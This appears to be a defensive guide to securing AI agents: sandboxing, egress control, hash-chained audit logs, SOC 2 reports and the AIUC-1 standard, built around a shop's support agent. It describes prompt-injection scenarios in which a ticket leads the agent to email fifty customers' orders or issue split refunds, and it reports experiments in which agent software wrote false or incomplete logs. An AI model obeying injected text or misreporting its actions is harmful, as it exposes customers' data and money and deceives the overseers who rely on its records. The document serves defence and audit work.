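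The same limits have to cover every channel, because a filter on web traffic does little if the email tool has its own connection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) recommends applying the limits to browsing, messaging, email, shell commands and add-ons.

A credential broker should hold the agent's credentials outside the sandbox. A microVM that contains the refund key protects the host but not the shop's money.

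One customer's data can leak to another even when the sandbox works perfectly, which makes the problem easy to miss. If one microVM handles Maria's ticket and then Tom's, Maria's address may still be in a temporary file when the agent starts on Tom's. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends creating a new sandbox for each session and discarding it afterwards. That removes leftover files, but it doesn't separate customers' data in a search index or memory store that all the sandboxes query. The index or store has to check which customer each query is for.

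### What an approved opening lets through

A sandbox can control only the effects that have to pass through it, and it usually controls them by destination. When the support agent issues two refunds of $175 for the mixer, the sandbox's filter forwards both calls because the shop put the refund service on its list of allowed destinations. The money then moves in a payment company's systems, outside the sandbox, so a stronger sandbox would make no difference. The refund service, or a gateway in front of it, has to enforce the refund limit.

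Email has the same weakness. An agent that follows an injected instruction to email fifty orders to a stranger sends the message through the shop's email provider, which is on the approved list because sending email is the agent's job. The network filter checks the provider's address, not the recipient's. Only the email tool or the mail gateway can apply a rule about recipients. NVIDIA warns in its documentation that every allowed endpoint is a possible way out for data. Ghosh states the same limit for *Tracekit Box*, which controls where an agent may connect but doesn't check what it sends. An approved service may also pass the data on.

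A sandbox restricts only the tools that run inside it. Pirch and colleagues describe IronClaw, a security-focused agent that runs tools in WebAssembly when it calls them directly, but not when it reaches them through an MCP server. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, found a similar gap when testing a gateway that checks tool calls. When two agent programs kept their built-in shell, file and web tools, the model used those for the sensitive action, so the gateway never received a request. A buyer should therefore ask for a list of every tool and where it runs, and switch off built-in tools that duplicate the controlled ones.

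### What a log entry should contain

An ordinary server log might record that the account "support-agent" called the refund service at 10:02. If a customer disputes the refund a month later, that entry won't show who asked for it, what the agent had read or which rule allowed it. A useful entry for the first mixer refund would look more like this:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
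|---|---|---|
| Agent | Support agent 2.4, copy 3 | Which of the five running copies acted |
| Person it acted for | Customer 20817, logged in | Whose request started the work |
| Model and prompt version | Exact model identifier; shop instructions, version 31 | Whether the behaviour began after an update |
| Input sources | Ticket 8812; order record 4502 | Where an injected instruction could have come from |
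| Tool call and arguments | Refund, order 4502, $175 | What the agent actually asked for |
| Authorization decision | Allowed by refund rule 12; no human approval needed | Whether a rule was wrong or something bypassed it |
| Result | Paid, payment reference 77120 | Whether the attempt succeeded |
| Time and shared identifier | 10:02:14 UTC, run 5531 | Which other actions belong to the same ticket |

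*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shorter minimum. It is a draft adopted by a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The draft requires a record of the agent's identity, the person or system it acts for, the tool, the action, the decision on that action, the time, and an identifier that links related events. It also requires two items missing from the table: any risk rating that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access with its cause. However, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that the draft doesn't require the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. Without the amount, the shop's log would show two permitted refunds, and neither would look unusual.

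The log should also include refused calls, since a run of refusals may be the first sign of an attack. Pirch and colleagues would also record permission checks, credential use, changes to the agent's memory and add-on installations. Memory changes matter because an instruction stored on Monday can affect how the agent handles a ticket on Friday.

The log's authorization field should contain an approval number that the company can look up in a system the agent doesn't control. Zhao gives an invented example in which a company's policy requires a person to approve each outgoing document through an authorization server. The agent emails a file after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window, and its log records the confirmation. But the server has no approval for that recipient and that file. The agent's own interface recorded the click, so the click can't replace the server's approval.

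### How a hash chain exposes changes

Someone who wants to hide a bad refund might edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits visible. It uses a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, h_i is its hash, and || joins two pieces of text end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS" as this value and SHA-256 as the hash function. Its checking program recomputes every hash from the start and reports the first that doesn't match.

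SHA-256 is too long to work by hand, but a toy function shows the idea. Write each entry as the order number followed by the amount in three digits, put the previous hash in front, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Start from 00. The log has one ordinary refund of $40 and then the two refunds for the mixer:

| Entry | Previous hash joined to the entry | Remainder after dividing by 97 |
|---|---|---|
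| 1: order 4471, $40 | 00 4471040 | 19 |
| 2: order 4502, $175 | 19 4502175 | 06 |
| 3: order 4502, $175 | 06 4502175 | 85 |

Entries 2 and 3 have the same content but different hashes, because each hash depends on everything before it. If somebody changes the amount in entry 2 to $75, its hash becomes 03, but the log shows 06. If the forger changes the logged hash to 03, entry 3's hash becomes 51 instead of 85. Deleting entry 2 doesn't work either, because entry 3 would then follow 19 and its hash would be 06.

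The forger can still recalculate the whole chain. A log with the hashes 19, 03 and 51 is consistent, and only someone who kept a copy of the original 85 can tell that it is false. Kodathala acknowledges that a complete rewrite can be detected only if someone stores the latest hash outside the system. The shop could send that hash every few minutes to a public timestamping service, which would learn nothing about customers from it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain for the same purpose and points out that relying on a log the operator controls still requires trusting the operator.

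Another defence is to mix a secret key into every hash. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a chain against 500 alterations, including edits, deletions and reordered entries, and detected all of them. This result is mathematically expected when the forger lacks the key, but anyone who has the key can still rewrite the log.

### What an intact chain cannot prove

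If the shop's log ends after entry 2, with the hashes 19 and 06, somebody may have cut off the third entry, or the agent's software may never have written it. The log looks the same in both cases. A copy of the third entry's hash, 85, kept outside the log would expose the cut, but if the software never wrote the entry, there would be no hash to copy.

Zhao proves this. Suppose that in one history the agent made two permitted refunds, and in another it also made a forbidden one that it left out of its log. The log is the same in both cases, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict, and no reliable method can conclude from it that every refund followed the rules. Disproving that claim takes only one refund in the payment company's records with no matching approval, provided the list of approvals is complete.

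In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this with a working coding agent. They added a hash chain to the agent's software, then made the software write false records, leaving out a model reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs. Omissions also happen without interference. SWE-agent, a research program for coding agents, sometimes rejected a model's reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in those records showed that anything was missing.

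A chain also can't show that an agent's stated reason is true. If a ticket contains the false line "the manager has approved this", the agent may log "refund issued because the manager approved it". The chain proves only that nobody has changed the log entry since. Even without an attacker, the same model generates the explanation, which may not describe what led to the refund. Investigators should give more weight to the ticket, the call and the authorization decision than to the explanation.

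### Why a second system should keep the record

Pirch and colleagues report that most of the agents they studied keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. They recommend allowing only the program running the agent to write to the log, and only by adding entries. This protects the log from the agent's tools but not from the program itself, which wrote the false entries in the *Hearsay* experiment.

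Dai and colleagues therefore kept a second record outside that program. One part recorded everything that passed between the program and the model, and the other recorded the processes started and the files changed. They then compared this record with the agent's log. Anything missing from the log was an omission, and anything found only in the log was an invention or a change. Using rules fixed before the runs, they found 64 of 66 alterations and had no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

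Both parts were necessary. In one experiment, the researchers had the agent's software change a failed test result to a pass before the model read it. The false result then appeared in both the agent's log and the outside record of the model's messages. The record of processes still held the failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

The detection rates come from short coding tasks run by one research team, so they may not carry over to a support agent. But the method is much older than AI, and accountants compare a company's books with its bank statements for the same reason. The shop already has two outside records, the payment company's statement and the mail gateway's delivery log, so it only has to compare them regularly with the agent's log.

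Comparing the agent's log with the gateway's works better if the agent has its own account. In Zhao's example, the agent's log has three emails and the gateway's has four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's log can distinguish these cases only if it records which program sent each message. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's system, the agent and each outside service keep separate records with a shared identifier. Each service records the request it received and doesn't rely on the agent's report of it.

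### Recording, detecting, stopping and reversing

The shop can have a complete, tamper-evident record of both mixer refunds and still lose the money. The record needs only an entry for each refund, but detecting the problem requires a program that adds up the refunds on each order and alerts a person. Preventing the loss requires a check before the payment. After that, the payment company has to recover the money, which may be impossible once the customer has withdrawn it.

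A delay between detecting an attack and stopping it can be expensive. Suppose an injected agent pays out $200 ten times a minute. If an alert goes out immediately but a supervisor takes fifteen minutes to read it and switch off the agent, the loss is $30,000. The $6,000 daily cap would have limited the loss without anyone having to respond.

Kodathala's gateway can stop a call because it decides before the call runs, and the decision takes at most 0.03 milliseconds. In *Tracekit Box*, a separate program signs each decision before a connection opens or a file changes, and the system stops the job if it can't keep a required record. But a logging fault can then halt customer support. The shop might accept that for refunds but let the agent keep answering questions about opening hours.

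Detection can also stop an agent if the warning reaches the systems that grant access. Under the IETF draft, services that receive a warning should reduce or end the agent's access, and they must not keep using revoked permissions. This shortens the delay in stopping the agent but doesn't remove it.

Reversal works best before an effect has left the sandbox. *Sandlock* can hold back an agent's file changes, show them to the operator and then apply or discard them. The operator can't discard an email that has already been delivered. The shop can leave time to cancel some actions by delaying them. If it holds refunds above $100 for an hour before payment, it can still cancel them when an alert arrives within that hour, though honest customers also wait.

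### Full logs and customers' privacy

The most useful log for an investigator would contain every ticket, prompt, tool result and reply. It would also be a second copy of the customer database, including complaints, addresses and perhaps medical details that customers mention when explaining a late return. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring each query to a model directly affects users' privacy, while monitoring the model's training does not. Pirch and colleagues recommend logging selectively and controlling who can read the log.

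If the shop cuts too much from the log, such as the recipient's address, it can't tell whether an email went to the right customer. One compromise is to keep a short permanent record and a full one that expires. The short record would include the order, amount, recipient, decision and result, plus a reference to the ticket instead of its text. The shop could delete the full prompts and replies after, say, 30 days, unless someone has opened an investigation. An attack discovered after that would be harder to reconstruct.

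Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. Kodathala's answer is to encrypt the sensitive contents of each row. When a customer asks for deletion, the system clears the encrypted contents but keeps the row, so the chain stays intact. This works only if the chain covers a stored hash of the contents rather than the contents themselves. That hash needs protection, because anyone could hash every possible phone number and look for a match. Hashing the encrypted version, or adding a secret random value before hashing, prevents this.

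The outside record needs limits too. Zhao suggests that it keep only the fields needed to check the claim, with restrictions on access and storage time. For example, a mail gateway can store the recipient and a hash of each attachment without keeping the attachment.

### Who provides the isolation and the logs

A company that provides only a model interface receives and returns text. It doesn't run the refund tool, so it can't put that tool in a sandbox or record whether the payment succeeded. If the shop builds its own agent on such an interface, it has to provide the isolation, egress control, credentials and audit trail itself, even if the model provider is well secured.

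Ready-made agent software still leaves some of the work to the customer. Anthropic's software kit starts an agent with its own shell, working folder and session files. If the customer runs it on their own infrastructure, which Anthropic's hosting guide covers, they also operate the sandbox. In the Managed Agents service, Anthropic runs both the agent and the sandbox, but the shop still decides which tools to connect and how large a refund those tools will accept. It also still needs a copy of the logs to compare with its own payment records.

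Even when a model provider runs no other part of an agent, its stored copies of model calls can serve as a check on the agent's operator, because the operator can't alter them. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their own outside record exactly. A customer who asks the provider to store nothing, for privacy, gives up this check.

Many businesses will rent an agent from a vendor that buys its model from another company. The vendor may run the sandbox, the model provider may hold the prompts, and the business's payment company will have the only independent record of refunds. The contract should state who operates each boundary, who writes each log, how long they keep it and how quickly the business can get a copy. It should also state who can switch the agent off at night, since an alert is of little use to a company that can't act on it.

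## What a SOC 2 report does and does not say about an agent

A shop that uses a vendor's support agent usually can't inspect the vendor's sandbox, key store or logs. It can ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant who has inspected some of these systems gives an opinion. If the vendor has sold help-desk software for years and added the agent in March, the shop needs to know whether the accountant examined the agent and, if so, what a favorable opinion means.

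### How the examination works

The rules are in two sets of criteria, which the AICPA (2022) attached to a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The description criteria govern how a company describes its system, and the Trust Services Criteria govern how an accountant judges the controls. An examination goes roughly like this:

1. The vendor's managers describe the system, including its software, staff, procedures and data, their promises to customers, and the controls meant to keep those promises.
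2. The managers state in writing that the description is fair and that the controls meet the criteria.
3. A firm of certified public accountants (CPAs), which must be independent of the vendor, examines the evidence. It might read policies, interview engineers, check settings and pick samples of records.
4. The firm gives its opinion on the description and the controls.

Suppose a vendor requires an engineer to review its agent's permissions every quarter. For a Type 1 report, which covers only the design of the controls, the accountant checks that the procedure exists and would work if followed. For a Type 2 report on a full year, the accountant looks for evidence that the reviews took place. A vendor that launched its agent in March can have a Type 1 report in April, before the first review. Only the Type 2 report lists the accountant's tests and their results.

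Even a Type 2 report covers only a past period. Prog Leasing (2026), a lease-to-own company, has one that covers its "Lease to Own Services System" from July 2024 to June 2025. A customer who read it in January 2026 would have learned little about the previous six months. Six months is a long time for an agent, because a vendor can replace its model or add a tool in an afternoon. The description criteria require managers to disclose significant changes made during the period the report covers. Their examples include changes to applications and to suppliers' systems, so a new model probably counts.

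An exception is a test in which a control failed. The accountant might pick 25 employees who left during the year and find that two of their accounts stayed open for a week. The report lists the exception, but the opinion can still be clean, for example if the vendor had cut off network access for all 25 on their last day. If the failures mean that the vendor hasn't met a criterion, the accountant qualifies the opinion and explains why. Someone who reads only the opinion will miss the exceptions, and a badge on the vendor's website shows neither the opinion nor the exceptions. A SOC 3 report, the version for general readers, contains an opinion but no detailed list of tests.

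### Outcomes instead of a list of controls

The Trust Services Criteria describe results and let each company choose how to achieve them. In its letter, the AICPA compares the criteria to COSO, a framework for internal control over financial reporting, and explains that neither requires "a specific array of controls". Managers identify their objectives and the threats to them, then choose controls that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. One vendor might keep the refund key in a credential broker, and another might keep it in an encrypted file that the agent's own software opens. Both could satisfy the access criteria, although the broker protects the key much better from an agent compromised by prompt injection.

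Many criteria contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives are the vendor's commitments to its customers and the requirements, including legal ones, for how the system should work. The vendor makes these commitments in contracts, service agreements and public statements. A promise of "enterprise-grade AI safety" gives the accountant almost nothing definite to test, unlike a promise to keep each customer's records separate.

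Buyers can use this. If the vendor promises all its customers that the agent will send order details only to the person who placed the order, its controls have to achieve that, and the accountant has a reason to ask how. The report might not cover a promise made only to the shop, because it is written for hundreds of customers.

Each criterion comes with points of focus, which are considerations for managers and auditors. Under the AICPA's text, nobody has to assess whether a company has addressed each one. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* says the company and its auditor should instead decide whether the controls materially meet the criteria. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* calls the points of focus revised in 2022 "new control requirements", which is too strong. An auditor may well ask why a company has ignored one,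 though.

### Which categories the report covers

The AICPA allows an accountant to report on any of the five SOC 2 categories alone, although people often describe security as the only compulsory one. All five categories share a set of common criteria, which make up the whole test for security. Every SOC 2 report therefore covers security, and the vendor decides what else to include.

Processing integrity is the optional category that matters most for overreach. It concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, and whether a system does what it is meant to do. The two $175 refunds for the mixer were accurate and prompt, but the shop's rule required a supervisor's approval for that total, so the agent had no authority to make them. A report on security alone might not address whether the refunds were authorised. The AICPA notes that companies usually address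 processing integrity only for a particular system or function, so the shop should ask whether the report covers refunds.

The availability criteria cover whether customers can reach the system and explicitly exclude what the system does, so they are less useful here than they sound. An agent that answers within seconds but refunds the wrong people can still meet them.

Including the confidentiality and privacy categories in a SOC 2 report can bring more of the agent into the examination. When a report covers both, the system's boundaries must include every component that handles confidential and personal information, from collection to disposal, even through informal procedures. The agent's saved conversations, memory and search index should then be in scope if they hold customers' details. If the report omits these categories, the vendor has more freedom to exclude those components.

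### Where the report's coverage ends

A SOC 2 report covers a particular system, not the whole company. The vendor's report might cover its "Help Desk Platform" and leave out the agent, even though customers reach both through the same login. The AICPA's definition of system boundaries allows this, since two services can share software and staff but have different boundaries. The shop should look in the report's system description for the agent's name, its model and the tools it can call. A phrase such as "AI-powered features" doesn't show that the accountant examined how the agent issues refunds.

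The report also may not cover controls at the vendor's own suppliers. Under the carve-out method, the description names the service a supplier provides and the types of controls the vendor expects it to have, but the accountant doesn't examine those controls. The report also has to describe how the vendor monitors the supplier. Under the inclusive method, the accountant examines the supplier's relevant controls as well.

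If the vendor carves out its model provider, a clean opinion doesn't cover how the provider stores prompts or who can read them. The shop would need to get the provider's own report and check that it covers the right service and roughly the same months as the vendor's. That report may in turn carve out a cloud host.

Some controls are the customer's job. The AICPA calls these complementary user entity controls, and the vendor designs its system on the assumption that customers will have them in place. For an agent, they might include choosing which tools to connect, setting the refund cap, removing former employees' access and reviewing the log. The vendor's accountant doesn't check whether the shop does any of this. If the vendor's list includes "customers are responsible for configuring agent permissions", the shop was responsible for the control that would have limited an injected ticket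 to one customer's record.

### The criteria that touch agents

Common criteria numbers start with CC, and processing integrity numbers start with PI. None of the wording below mentions AI agents, so the verdicts depend on how naturally each criterion applies to an agent.

| Criterion | Subject | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC6.1 | Controlling access to information | Fits | Software accounts, encryption and keys all fall under it |
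| CC6.2 | Approving users before they get credentials, and removing access later | Fits if interpreted | The agent needs its own account, an owner and a trigger for removal |
| CC6.3 | Access by role, responsibility or system design, considering least privilege and separation of duties | Fits if interpreted | A loose reading would accept the support role, which opens 200,000 records |
| CC6.6 | Protection against threats from outside the system | Fits if interpreted | An injected ticket comes from outside, but through a channel open to everyone |
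| CC6.7 | Restricting and protecting information that people or processes send or move | Fits | An agent is a process, so its emails are included |
| CC6.8 | Preventing or detecting malicious software | Silent on injection | A tampered connector is software, but an injected paragraph isn't |
| CC7.1 and CC7.2 | Watching for vulnerabilities and unusual activity | Fits if interpreted | Someone has to define "unusual" for an agent that stays within its permissions |
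| CC7.3 to CC7.5 | Assessing, responding to and recovering from incidents | Fits | The response plan needs a way to switch off the agent |
| CC8.1 | Authorising, testing and approving changes | Fits if interpreted | New instructions, tools and model versions have to count as changes |
| CC9.2 | Managing risks from vendors and business partners | Fits | The model provider and connector makers are vendors |
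| PI1.1 to PI1.5 (optional) | Specifications, inputs, processing, outputs and storage | Fits if interpreted | The vendor needs a written rule for a correct refund |
| None | Stopping the model from obeying text it should only read | Silent | Only the general wording on threats and risk applies |

A vendor can easily satisfy CC7.2, the monitoring criterion, with tools that would miss an agent hijacked by prompt injection. The vendor may watch for failed logins and overloaded servers, which would not reveal an agent looking up fifty customers' orders while handling one ticket. Counting customer records per ticket would make those lookups stand out, because a ticket normally concerns one customer. CC7.2 covers both kinds of monitoring, and the vendor's managers choose which to use.

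Change management under CC8.1 raises a similar problem, because a support manager may be able to edit the agent's instructions on a settings page without the testing and approval that vendors have long required for new code. Adding "be generous with upset customers" could affect more refunds than a month of code updates. The model can also change without any action by the vendor if the vendor calls a model name that the provider points to its latest version. The vendor has to request a fixed version to test a model before using it.

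Wolf & Company reads the 2022 points of focus as calling for separation of duties in changes, so that no one can approve or test their own work. If one AI agent writes the vendor's code and another agent running on the same model reviews it, a strict accountant might want a person to approve the change.

CC9.2 requires the vendor to assess and manage the risks its suppliers pose, which fits an agent that relies on another company's model. It may not achieve much, though, because the vendor might meet it by reading the model provider's SOC 2 report once a year, and that report has the same gaps as the vendor's own.

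### Whether SOC 2 assumes that users are human

A common complaint is that SOC 2 was written for human users, and some of the AICPA's wording supports this. Its glossary defines a system as infrastructure, software, procedures and data that people design, implement and operate. The AICPA also expects people with "the necessary authority and competence" to operate the controls. The criteria on the control environment cover background checks, training, performance reviews and discipline, and one point of focus concerns excessive pressure on staff. Some of these measures can't apply to an agent, which has no employment history to check and can't be disciplined.

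The access criteria, by contrast, cover software as well as people. The points of focus under CC6.1 include identifying both before they get access to information, and CC6.7 refers to authorised processes. The glossary defines external users as authorised users who aren't the company's own personnel, and doesn't require them to be human. That is broader than the formal role-based access model of Ferraiolo and colleagues, in which a user is a human being. Companies had millions of automated accounts before agents existed, and accountants could already examine them.

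The complaint is therefore wrong about access but partly right about judgment. When a vendor hires a support worker who can issue refunds, the criteria lead the accountant to ask about that person's competence, training and supervision. When an agent takes over the same work, the accountant can treat it as software and ask only about its account and software changes, even though it has the same discretion the worker had. The accountant could also ask for a named owner, tests of the agent's competence and supervision of its decisions, but the criteria don't include an instruction to do so.

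Agents that borrow human accounts are hard to audit even where the wording of the SOC 2 criteria fits them. *AIエージェントでSOC 2のアクセス管理に盲点 人間のIDを借りるエージェントをどう監査するか* (三村, 2026), a Japanese trade article, identifies such agents as a blind spot in SOC 2 access management. If an agent works through an employee's login, the account list shows an employee with an approved role, and the accountant has no reason to suspect that an agent exists. The article recommends that companies review agents' identities, permissions, logs and retirement under CC6.1 to CC6.3, CC8.1 and CC9.2.

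An agent left running after its project ends may keep its access for years, because nobody tells the IT department to close its account, as the personnel department does when an employee leaves. A removal date or a regular check by the agent's owner would solve this, and CC6.2 is broad enough for an accountant to ask for either.

### How a clean report and a vulnerable agent can coexist

Suppose the vendor gets a clean Type 2 report that covers the agent. A week later, an attacker sends the shop a ticket with a hidden instruction to email fifty orders to an outside address, and the agent obeys. This could happen even if every control the accountant tested worked.

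| Control in the report | The accountant's test | What happens during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Staff log in with a password and a second factor | Inspects the login settings | The attacker never logs in |
| Managers approve the role of each account | Finds the approval for the agent's support role | The agent reads the orders within that role |
| The vendor encrypts data on disks and networks | Inspects the settings | The database decrypts the orders for the agent, and they leave over an encrypted connection |
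| Servers scan for malicious software | Confirms that the scanner is running | The ticket contains only text |
| Engineers review code before release | Finds a review for every change in a sample | The code stays the same |
| Staff investigate security alerts | Finds an investigation for every alert in a sample | Nothing triggers an alert |

The accountant may have made no mistake, because the opinion concerns whether the controls in the description meet the criteria, and the managers described controls over staff, servers and code. No one attacked the agent as part of the examination because the criteria don't require it. Penetration testing is listed only as one type of evaluation that managers might consider.

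Someone could object that this accountant was too lenient. The AICPA defines security to include protection against unauthorised disclosure, misuse of software and improper use of information, and the theft of fifty orders involves all three. It also lists new technologies among the sources of risk, and the common criteria require a company to assess its risks. Prompt injection is now a well-known threat, and an accountant aware of it could conclude that the vendor's risk assessment was inadequate or its controls badly designed, and qualify the opinion.

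That is a reasonable reading, and probably the better one for an agent with access to customer records, but it depends on the accountant knowing to ask. The shop can find out by searching both the vendor's risk assessment and the list of tests for prompt injection, under whatever name the vendor uses. If neither document mentions it, a clean opinion is no evidence that the agent can resist it.

The vendor can supply separate evidence. The accounting firm EY advises service providers to combine continuous automated checks, penetration tests by experienced people, exercises that test how well staff detect and respond to attacks, and assessments of new or changed systems before release. The shop would have learned more about injected tickets from testing the agent before its March launch than from the six controls above.

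### What a sample can miss

Accountants often can't inspect every event in a year, so they pick a sample. Suppose a control should apply to every refund but fails for a share p of them. If the accountant picks n refunds at random, the chance that all of them are fine is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a failure rate of 1% and a sample of 25, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%. The shop's agent issues 100 refunds a day, or 36,500 a year, so a 1% failure rate means 365 bad refunds a year, and the accountant would have about a 78% chance of seeing none of them.

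| Refunds sampled | Chance of finding a 0.1% failure rate | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2% | 22% | 72% | 93% |
| 60 | 6% | 45% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A sample of 25 works well for finding controls that staff routinely ignore, which is often what the accountant wants to know, but poorly for finding rare failures. If 25 sampled refunds show no problems, the accountant can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 11%, and a rate that high would mean more than 4,000 bad refunds a year. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure when 1% of refunds fail, the accountant would need to sample 299.

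The formula also assumes that failures are scattered at random, but attacks tend to come in bursts. If an attacker drains refunds on a single day, and the accountant checks every refund from 25 randomly chosen days of the year, the accountant has a 25 in 365 chance, or about 7%, of checking the day of the attack.

The accountant also draws the sample from all of the vendor's customers. If 300 businesses of equal size use the agent and the accountant picks 25 refunds at random, there is an 8% chance that at least one belongs to the shop. The report is therefore weak evidence about the shop's own settings, though it may be good evidence about the vendor's usual practice.

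Accountants can test an automated control with fewer samples than a manual one, because it applies the same rule every time. For a refund service with a fixed daily cap, the accountant can try one refund above the cap and see whether the service refuses it. The accountant then checks that, throughout the year, the cap was in place and only authorised people could change it. This is stronger evidence than 25 samples of a clerk's work, provided every refund must pass through the service.

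The same shortcut doesn't work for a limit that exists only in the model's instructions. A model that refuses a $350 refund once may allow it when the customer words the request differently. Testing a larger sample of ordinary tickets helps with everyday errors but not much with attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the request until it works. An accountant should therefore test the refund service as an automated control and treat the agent's own choices as less predictable.

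For some failures, the accountant can check every payment instead of a sample. A program could add up the whole year's refunds by order and list every total above $200 that has no supervisor's approval, including the one for the mixer. This only works for rules that someone has written down precisely, which is another reason to put the refund limit outside the model's instructions.

### What the AICPA has proposed

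The AICPA announced a proposed update of the Trust Services Criteria on 28 October 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Older articles that describe SOC 2 as having no AI content on the way are therefore out of date. Umesh reports that new points of focus in the draft cover:

- AI governance
- monitoring of models
- prompt manipulation
- data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from
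- disclosure of outputs that AI has generated
- management of training data
- risks from automated decision-making

Prompt manipulation is the listed item closest to the injected ticket, and automated decision-making could include the mixer refunds. The list has no separate item for agents' accounts, tool permissions or spending limits, although the general access criteria presumably apply to them.

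All seven are points of focus. If the AICPA keeps its rule that companies don't have to address each one, a vendor could still get a clean report without testing its agent for prompt injection. The change would help anyway, because an accountant who works through the points of focus would see prompt injection named, and a vendor would find it harder to explain leaving it out of its risk assessment.

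The draft would also combine overlapping criteria, remove some that are no longer needed and add requirements in areas that need more attention. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, which describes a webcast by the accounting firm, predicts that the new criteria will be specific to SOC 2 and SOC 3 examinations. The current criteria also serve other purposes, such as examinations of manufacturers and distributors, which helps explain their general wording.

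The AICPA is accepting comments on the new criteria until 15 January 2027. If it approves them, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them early. A vendor that waits until they are required and has an accountant examine calendar year 2028 wouldn't have a report under the new criteria until early 2029. A shop that buys an agent before then will probably have to rely on a report under the current criteria, unless it persuades the vendor to adopt the new ones sooner.

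In November 2026 the AICPA also asked for comments on the SOC 2 description criteria, which govern how a company describes its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Changes to these criteria could matter as much to buyers of agents as the new points of focus. The most useful addition would be a requirement to list each agent's model, tools, permissions and suppliers. The shop could then see within minutes whether the examination included the agent it is paying for.

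### Whether the existing criteria are enough

The AICPA's basic design supports the view that the existing criteria can cover agents. A criterion that requires protection from outside threats still applies when a new threat appears, whereas a rule requiring a particular prompt filter might soon be out of date. In 2022, the AICPA also responded to new technological threats by revising the points of focus and leaving the criteria unchanged (EY, 2022). EY's more recent advice on AI risks presents SOC reporting as a way for customers to understand how a company's controls address those risks.

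The case for agent-specific content is that general criteria leave too much to the accountant's judgment. One accountant might ask a vendor for injection test results, while another might accept a different vendor's firewall as protection from outside threats. Both vendors would get clean reports under the same criterion, and the shop couldn't tell them apart without reading every test. KPMG includes the examination team's competence among the things to consider when AI is involved, which suggests that accountants can't be assumed to understand AI.

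EY and KPMG both sell these examinations, so neither has much reason to argue that a SOC 2 report is the wrong tool. The wording of the criteria supports the first view in principle, since an informed accountant could apply most of them to an agent today. But what every accountant must check matters more to a buyer, and on that the second view is more convincing. The proposed points of focus would only partly address its concern. The AICPA is already going beyond SOC 2 with a separate certification for AI systems and agents. The Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

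## Standards and laws that set requirements for agents

The AICPA's partner in the new certification is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that wrote AIUC-1, a standard specifically for AI agents. No law requires vendors to follow it. Existing laws cover encryption, access and logs, but most predate AI agents and barely address isolation or prompt injection. The standards that fit agents best are voluntary unless a customer writes them into a contract.

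### What AIUC-1 asks for

AIUC-1 covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 entries for the January 2026 version. That number can change because AIUC updates the standard every quarter. The January revision added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). AIUC released another version in July, so a buyer should check which version a certificate refers to.

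Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that an auditor can check. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system) in July 2026, happens to use an unauthorised refund as its example. The relevant controls are:

- **D003.1:** settings that authorise and validate tool calls
- **D003.2:** limits on the rate or value of transactions
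- **D003.3:** records of tool calls
- **D003.4:** human approval for sensitive actions, which is a supplemental control
- **D004.1:** an independent test that attempts unauthorised actions, access to restricted data and decisions outside the agent's scope

This is much more specific than the Trust Services Criteria, which let the vendor choose its own controls. But AIUC-1 doesn't set the refund limit, and a per-call limit would still miss the split refund for the mixer. The D004.1 test would reveal the gap if the tester thought of splitting a refund. AIUC also recommended to the Board that companies monitor the sequence of an agent's actions as well as its final output.

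AIUC-1 also has requirements for data and logs. Aguardic, which sells software for meeting the standard, lists E015 as a requirement to log the model's activity. In the summary of AIUC-1's *Data & Privacy* requirements, A003 restricts the agent to data relevant to its task, partly through role-based permissions, and A005 separates customers' data with authorisation checks and namespaces (labelled sections of a shared store). A005 addresses leaks between a vendor's customers, but it wouldn't stop a program written by the agent from opening other files on the same machine, so a buyer who wants a sandbox should ask about it separately.

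### Who tests the agent and who certifies it

An outside auditor accredited for AIUC-1 assesses the vendor's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests and repeats them, then reviews the results and issues the certificate. Fieldguide (2026), an AI company that announced its own certificate in May, says the tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter.

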